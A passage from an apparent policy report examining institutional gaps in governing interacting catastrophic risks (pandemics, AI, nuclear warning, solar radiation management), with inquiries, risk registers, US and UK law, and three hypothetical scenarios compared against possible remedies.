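| World Health Organization (WHO) | Operating without the United States since January 2026. Its Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, needs an agreed annex and 60 ratifications to take effect | It must alert the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to events in that agency's field. It has no similar duty for AI |
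| Biological Weapons Convention | In force since 1975, with no inspectors | It covers pathogens made by any method, including with AI |
| Environmental treaties | In force, but none says how to run a cooling programme | One bans hostile changes to the environment. None provides for a war that interrupts peaceful SRM |
| AI security institutes | Operating. They test models but do not license them | They test whether models help with biological and cyber attacks |
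| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks, but military uses are exempt |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Mostly voluntary, though some laws now require them | They cover biological and cyber misuse, usually one at a time |

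Explicit duties to look at other fields fall mainly on the newer AI bodies. Health and nuclear organisations have few such duties towards AI, but broadly worded rules can cover dangers their drafters did not foresee. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents meant for hostile use "whatever their origin or method of production". WHO's health regulations require governments to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, whatever its cause. If the event falls within the IAEA's field, WHO must then tell that agency at once, so for health and nuclear hazards the law already requires the handover that critics say is missing.

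The AI rules cover individual dangers better than the interactions between them. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk partly by the deaths or damage from "a single incident", so several smaller failures that add up to a disaster might not count. The voluntary code of practice for the EU's AI Act includes chain reactions among the features that can make a risk systemic. But the Act's military exemption leaves out AI used in nuclear warning, where such chain reactions could do the most harm.

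AI companies often revise their safety frameworks. As of May 2026, the latest versions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind dated from April 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025, according to references in *Converging Risks* by the Federation of American Scientists. These frameworks typically set a separate threshold for each dangerous capability, so a model could fall just short of two thresholds and still help someone whose plan needed both capabilities.

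### What inquiries and exercises have found

American infrastructure policy is a fair counterexample to the claim that institutions consider risks in isolation. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes federal programmes that assess how major systems depend on one another and encourage redundancy. One agency coordinates this work across 16 sectors, including energy, water and health care. FEMA, the American disaster agency, also handles much more than storms and floods. The same service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* reports that a House subcommittee counted eleven occasions in 2022 and 2023 when FEMA helped with emergencies outside its main disaster law.

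In Britain, preparing for one emergency took staff away from preparing for another. In *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found "serious flaws" in the country's emergency systems. An exercise called Cygnus had shown in October 2016 that Britain was not ready for severe pandemic flu. Much of the follow-up work then stopped because officials moved to planning for an exit from the European Union without a deal.

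The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments analyse how different risks could combine to worsen an emergency, and how long-term and short-term risks interact. It also recommended radically simplifying the bodies responsible. The two recommendations are compatible, but the second limits how governments can carry out the first, because a new committee for every pair of hazards would add to the confusion that the inquiry criticised.

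The United States ran a similar test in 2019 called Crimson Contagion. The exercise, led by the health department, simulated a flu pandemic and involved 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. Participants were often unsure which agency was in charge, and COVID-19 caused much of the same confusion when it arrived within months. Both countries had practised for a single hazard. Their failures show that organisations struggle to work together even then, but not how much worse a second hazard would have made things.

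### An outbreak during a military crisis

Three hypothetical cases can help to locate the gaps between institutions. They are analysis, not findings, although parts of each have real precedents.

In the first, two nuclear-armed states are in a stand-off when soldiers on one side fall ill with an unknown disease. Military doctors would probably notice before the national health agency. Civilian doctors would need case counts and samples to contain the outbreak, and commanders would need the doctors' judgement of whether it was natural. The other government would need some evidence that its rival was not preparing to accuse it.

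Governments have a strong reason to keep such information secret, because an enemy could use it to estimate how many soldiers can fight. In March 2020 COVID-19 broke out on the American aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and eventually infected more than 1,200 of its crew of about 4,800. The captain wrote to his superiors asking to move most of the crew ashore. The letter reached the press, and the Navy removed him from command. Around the same time, the Pentagon told its bases and commands to stop publishing their own case numbers, to protect military operations.

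Nobody would have clear authority over both sides. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack at any member state's request, but the experts need the host country's permission to enter. A government can also complain to the Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia did this in 2022, during its war in Ukraine, alleging that American-backed laboratories there were working on biological weapons. UN disarmament officials said they knew of no such programme. The Council rejected Russia's call for an investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions.

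Russia's complaint shows how little the procedure can do to calm a crisis. Members voted largely along existing alliances, and an honest accuser or an innocent suspect would have faced the same problem. A narrower arrangement might work better. Governments could agree in peacetime to exchange a pathogen's genetic sequence through their health agencies without disclosing how many soldiers were sick. The sequence alone would not prove who was responsible, but laboratories in several countries could check it independently.

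### A fault in commercial warning software

Suppose a company supplies a military warning centre with software that merges satellite and radar data, and an update makes the software misread a rare kind of reflection. The company's engineers might notice first, perhaps because another customer reported strange results. Only the military could remove the software from the centre, and it might have to rely on the company to learn which versions had the fault.

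The warning would get through only if the company knew that its product affected nuclear decisions and the military knew about failures elsewhere. Secrecy could prevent both. The Federation of American Scientists warns that gaps in understanding and responsibility can open when one organisation builds and maintains a system and another uses it. It adds that different parts of the armed forces test AI against different standards, and that tracing an error to one of many data sources can be extremely difficult. These arguments are based on how the institutions work, and the report offers no documented case of these problems in nuclear warning.

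Aviation has had a comparable failure. In 2017 Boeing engineers learned that a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. Boeing did not inform airlines or the American regulator for more than a year, until after an October 2018 crash that involved a faulty sensor. Investigators did not conclude that the missing alert alone caused the crash.

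A contract could require the supplier to report every known fault and every update within a fixed time. The military could keep a list of the systems that use each model, so that one report would reach everyone running them. An AI security institute that found a fault could use the same list. These steps would have to be taken during ordinary maintenance, because officers would have only minutes once an alarm had sounded. The fail-safe reviews proposed for nuclear forces would be a natural place to check that they had been taken.

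After the false alarm of 1979, the American military fixed such a gap by building a separate test centre, so that nobody would need to run training scenarios on the live warning computers. This was simple because the military owned the computers and could decide for itself. A company that serves many customers from one model might be less willing to maintain a special version.

### Interrupted cooling after a war

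In the third case, a war destroys airfields and ends a programme that was cooling the planet. Satellites would show the particle layer thinning, and scientists could work out how much warming to expect. A successor would need to know how much cooling the programme had provided, where its spare aircraft were and how to make the particles. Aircrews would also need safe routes through airspace that armies had just been fighting over.

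No treaty specifies who could take over or who would have to pay. A 1977 convention bans the hostile use of environmental modification techniques, but it doesn't require anyone to continue a peaceful programme. The Security Council could call for the programme to continue, though a permanent member that had fought in the war could veto the resolution. The particles fall out of the atmosphere slowly, so governments would have some time to negotiate.

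The IAEA's work in Ukraine suggests that a specialised body could help. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, and IAEA experts have been stationed there since that September. In October 2025, after the plant had been without outside power for about four weeks, the agency helped arrange local ceasefires so that crews could repair the lines. Its founders did not design it to work between two armies, but it succeeded because both sides already knew it, accepted its technical knowledge and had their own reasons to avoid an accident.

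The IAEA could not order either army to leave, so the plant remained in danger. A cooling programme would be in a worse position because it has no equivalent agency. The military has clear authority over its warning software but might have only minutes to act, while governments would have months to restart SRM but nobody would be in charge.

### The American law of 2022

Congress tried to have these dangers assessed together through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The original bill would have set up an interagency committee to study the full range of risks, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. The final law instead gave the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA. Under the U.S. Code, they must coordinate with representatives of 16 named groups of officials, from the national security adviser to the space agency.

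The list omits the Department of Agriculture, although failed harvests after a large nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions. It includes the US Agency for International Development, which the government closed in 2025. The Secretary can add other participants, so a good assessment is still possible, but a fixed list like this needs regular revision.

The law requires expert estimates of "cumulative" catastrophic and existential risk over 30 years, as well as separate estimates for specific threats. It does not explicitly require officials to assess how one threat changes another. A cumulative estimate could include these interactions, or it could be a sum of the separate risks that counts some of them twice. Officials must also explain what limits their ability to estimate the total.

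The first assessment, the RAND report by Willis and colleagues that gave no total, was due in December 2023. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, dates its publication to about the end of October 2024, some ten months late. The law requires a new assessment only every ten years, so the next is not due until late 2033, but the AI systems described in the first were out of date within two years.

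The Act's planning requirements come closer to addressing combined disasters. They call for a strategy to meet people's basic needs, including how it would work if several levels of critical infrastructure were out of action for a long time. Under notes to the U.S. Code, FEMA must lead an exercise within a year of adding the strategy to federal plans, and Congress must receive a report on the results within another year.

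Such an exercise could provide the missing evidence, but the public might never see it. Legis1, a legislative news service, reports that the government does not release the results of its national exercises. In 2020 auditors found that FEMA had no formal system for tracking the lessons from these exercises. The Department of Homeland Security agreed and introduced one. Staffing is also a concern. In February 2025 GAO, Congress's audit office, added FEMA's disaster workforce to its list of high-risk problems.

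### Risk registers

A risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it expects to face, usually with an estimate of how likely and how damaging each is. President Trump ordered the first American register in March 2025, in *Executive Order 14239* (2025). The deadline was 240 days later, in mid-November. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, still described the register as yet to be implemented.

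The order covers "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure. Read literally, this leaves out accidents such as a faulty software update, which is neither natural nor malicious. The strategy is ambiguous about combined risks. It criticises existing policies for managing "isolated emergencies rather than systemic disruption", which is close to what critics of single-risk institutions say. But it also rejects planning for "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", and an official could apply that description to almost any joint catastrophe.

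Officials could satisfy both demands by testing the links between risks. They can check whether a hospital network and a warning centre depend on the same cloud company, and record the answer in the register, even though a nuclear war during a pandemic may sound speculative.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of a classified assessment, gives the likelihood and impact of many separate risks. The July edition puts a pandemic and the loss of drinking water among the most severe, and adds a failure of digital resilience, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article by the BCI, an institute for business continuity specialists. Scores for separate risks can't show that a digital failure would be worse during a pandemic.

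The British system also separates sudden events from slow trends. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, the security minister, Jarvis (2025), said the register covers discrete emergencies likely within two to five years. A separate document, the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 longer-term risks. When a member of Parliament asked about including scenarios in which people lose control of AI, Jarvis (2026) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk.

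An outbreak caused with AI would fall partly under each document. The division may be reasonable, because slow trends and sudden emergencies require different planning. Jarvis said that officials consider whether long-term trends change the likelihood or impact of sudden emergencies, and the chronic analysis has a chapter on cross-cutting issues. Britain therefore has a process for finding links, but outsiders could judge whether it works if the government published scores for the most important ones.

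Scoring every link would be impractical, because the 26 chronic risks alone form 325 pairs. Analysts could first ask whether one hazard in each pair would disable a safeguard against the other, and score only the pairs where it would.

### The International Science Council's search for escalating hazards

A 2023 project offers one way to reduce the number of pairs. The International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies around the world, had worked with UNDRR on a catalogue of 302 hazards. Researchers from both organisations and three other institutions then asked which of them could escalate into a global catastrophe. Drawing partly on 254 survey responses, they identified ten:

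- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter
- radiation
- infrastructure disruption
- hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

They added AI and climate change, which were missing from the list but could create or amplify other hazards. The 302 hazards form 45,451 pairs, while the final 12 items form only 66, which a government could examine in a few months. However, the shorter list may leave out a hazard that seems harmless alone but matters in combination with others. The fog at Tenerife, for example, would not have made a list of hazards likely to kill hundreds of people on a runway.

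The researchers also drew a diagram of interactions and described ten weaknesses in governance, each with a past disaster as an example. For instance, Fukushima illustrates poor coordination and Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed capacity. These cases make the weaknesses believable, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so the examples can't show how often institutions fail. The diagram also doesn't show which connections are strong.

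UNDRR recommends that central parts of government take charge of the worst risks, because ordinary emergency managers already have enough to do. It also suggests looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that could stop a disaster from growing. For an AI failure, this might be a way to disconnect a faulty model from every system that uses it. Finding such actions requires knowledge of the technology, so a central office could organise the search but would need specialists to carry it out.

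### The Federation of American Scientists and Future of Life Institute project

From 2025 to 2026, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute organised the most direct attempt to bring nuclear, biological, cyber and AI specialists together. The Institute also paid for it, and more than 300 people attended its workshops. The organisers started from the view that these specialists had too little shared language. The Federation's short guide for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, argues that AI risks cut across institutions that governments have organised by sector.

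The project itself shows how hard it is to avoid organising work around single risks. Five of its six round tables covered one subject each: nuclear command, biology, cyber operations, military AI, and highly autonomous systems. Only the sixth was about how the fields fit together. Climate was not among the main subjects, so the project offers little on SRM.

Its final report recommends building up the government's technical capacity as the foundation for five kinds of action:

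1. Test AI systems under realistic conditions and watch for dangerous capabilities.
2. Control the technology itself, including chips, model weights and access to dangerous capabilities.
3. Set stricter rules for high-risk uses, and check that the people in charge can really overrule a machine.
4. Give defenders a head start over attackers, for example by releasing powerful models to them first.
5. Prepare hospitals, networks and governments for the failures that prevention misses.

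Most of these proposals would be sensible even if the risks never interacted. The ones that would do most against combined risks are more specific. A national centre would collect reports of AI incidents and near misses. Governments would exchange warnings through both secret and open channels, using shared terms for kinds of failure. Exercises would test how problems spread between fields, and a reserve of specialists with security clearance would help in a crisis.

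The Federation of American Scientists warns that indicators can turn into "dashboard theater" if nobody acts on them. The same could happen to incident reports. The project leaves open who would run the new capacity, though it lists the commerce, defence, energy and homeland security departments among the options. It also leaves open who is accountable when an updated model causes a failure further down the line. These questions matter more than the number of recommendations, because the case of the faulty warning software depends on who must tell whom.

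### The case for specialists and general preparedness

Specialists may be right to resist a reorganisation. People who have spent their careers on missile warning know which sensor readings are odd, and a coordinator who has spent a year on each of five hazards probably does not. Close ties within a field also help people act quickly. Panjabi's team could decide not to escalate the Cambodian case in 2023 because it knew the disease and had agreed in advance which sign to look for.

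Merging institutions can also weaken them. The United States combined 22 agencies, including FEMA, into the Department of Homeland Security in 2003, largely in response to terrorism. Two years later, the government badly mishandled Hurricane Katrina. Congress then strengthened FEMA and returned responsibilities that the department had moved elsewhere. Local officials also made serious mistakes, so the merger was not the only cause of the failure, but having a single department for many threats did not guarantee a good response to each.

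If a coordinator adds a step to the process of passing on warnings, it helps only if it makes the other steps reliable enough to make up for the one it adds. Suppose a warning gets through only if somebody notices a problem, sees that it matters to another body, passes it on and persuades that body to act. To use invented figures, if each step works 90% of the time, the whole chain works about 66% of the time. Adding a coordinator as a fifth step with the same reliability lowers this to about 59%. If the coordinator also raises the reliability of the other four steps to 95%, the chain works about 73% of the time.

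Supporters of general preparedness would spend less on forecasting interactions and more on measures that work in many disasters. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) takes this approach. It says nobody can predict exactly how risks will unfold, and describes national stockpiles and response teams that can deal with consequences common to many emergencies. Food reserves, for example, would help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or a termination shock. Suppose ten unrelated hazards each have a 0.2% chance a year of cutting off a region's food. A food reserve that works for all ten would be needed in about 2% of years, about ten times as often as a plan that works for only one.

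This argument is strong for the response and resilience layers of defence but weaker for prevention, because storing food does not make a false missile warning less likely. General measures can also share a hidden weakness. For example, a backup radio network may need the same cloud service as the phones. Somebody still has to look for such dependencies, so general preparedness requires a modest form of the analysis it was supposed to avoid.

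### What each remedy would catch

The remedies differ most in when they work. Agreements, registers and exercises have to work before a crisis, while reserves help after prevention has failed. The table applies the remedies to the three hypothetical cases.

| Remedy | Outbreak in a military crisis | Faulty warning software | SRM interrupted by war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written agreement between specialist bodies | Could get samples and sequences to doctors on both sides | Could make the supplier report faults and updates | Could name a successor and share technical plans |
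| Register that records links | Could reveal that nobody has planned for the two together | Could show which systems share a model | Could count SRM's dependence on peace before it starts |
| AI incident reports | Little help unless AI misread the outbreak | Could bring in failures from other users | Little help unless the control software failed |
| Exercise with two hazards | Could show whether health data reach commanders | Could show whether officers can work without the software | Could test whether a second country can restart flights |
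| National coordinator | Could settle which agency leads at home | Could set rules beforehand but is too slow during an alarm | Has no authority over other countries |
| General reserves | Would help treat the sick | Would not prevent a mistaken launch | Would feed people while temperatures rose |

Written agreements cover all three cases and cost little, but only for combinations that somebody has thought of. An exercise can reveal others, although its value depends on whether officials then fix the problems they find. The UK government reported in its response to the inquiry that it had since created a single cabinet committee for resilience and designed a national programme of exercises. That committee could add a second hazard to an exercise it was already planning, such as a three-day network failure in the second week of a simulated epidemic.

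A government that started with agreements and such exercises would soon learn whether it also needed a permanent coordinator. A new office would mostly add delay if participants already knew whom to call and got the information in time, but if two agencies each assumed the other was in charge, somebody above both would have to decide. For SRM, governments would have to settle that question before the first large deployment, because a country that already depended on the cooling would have little power to insist on better terms.
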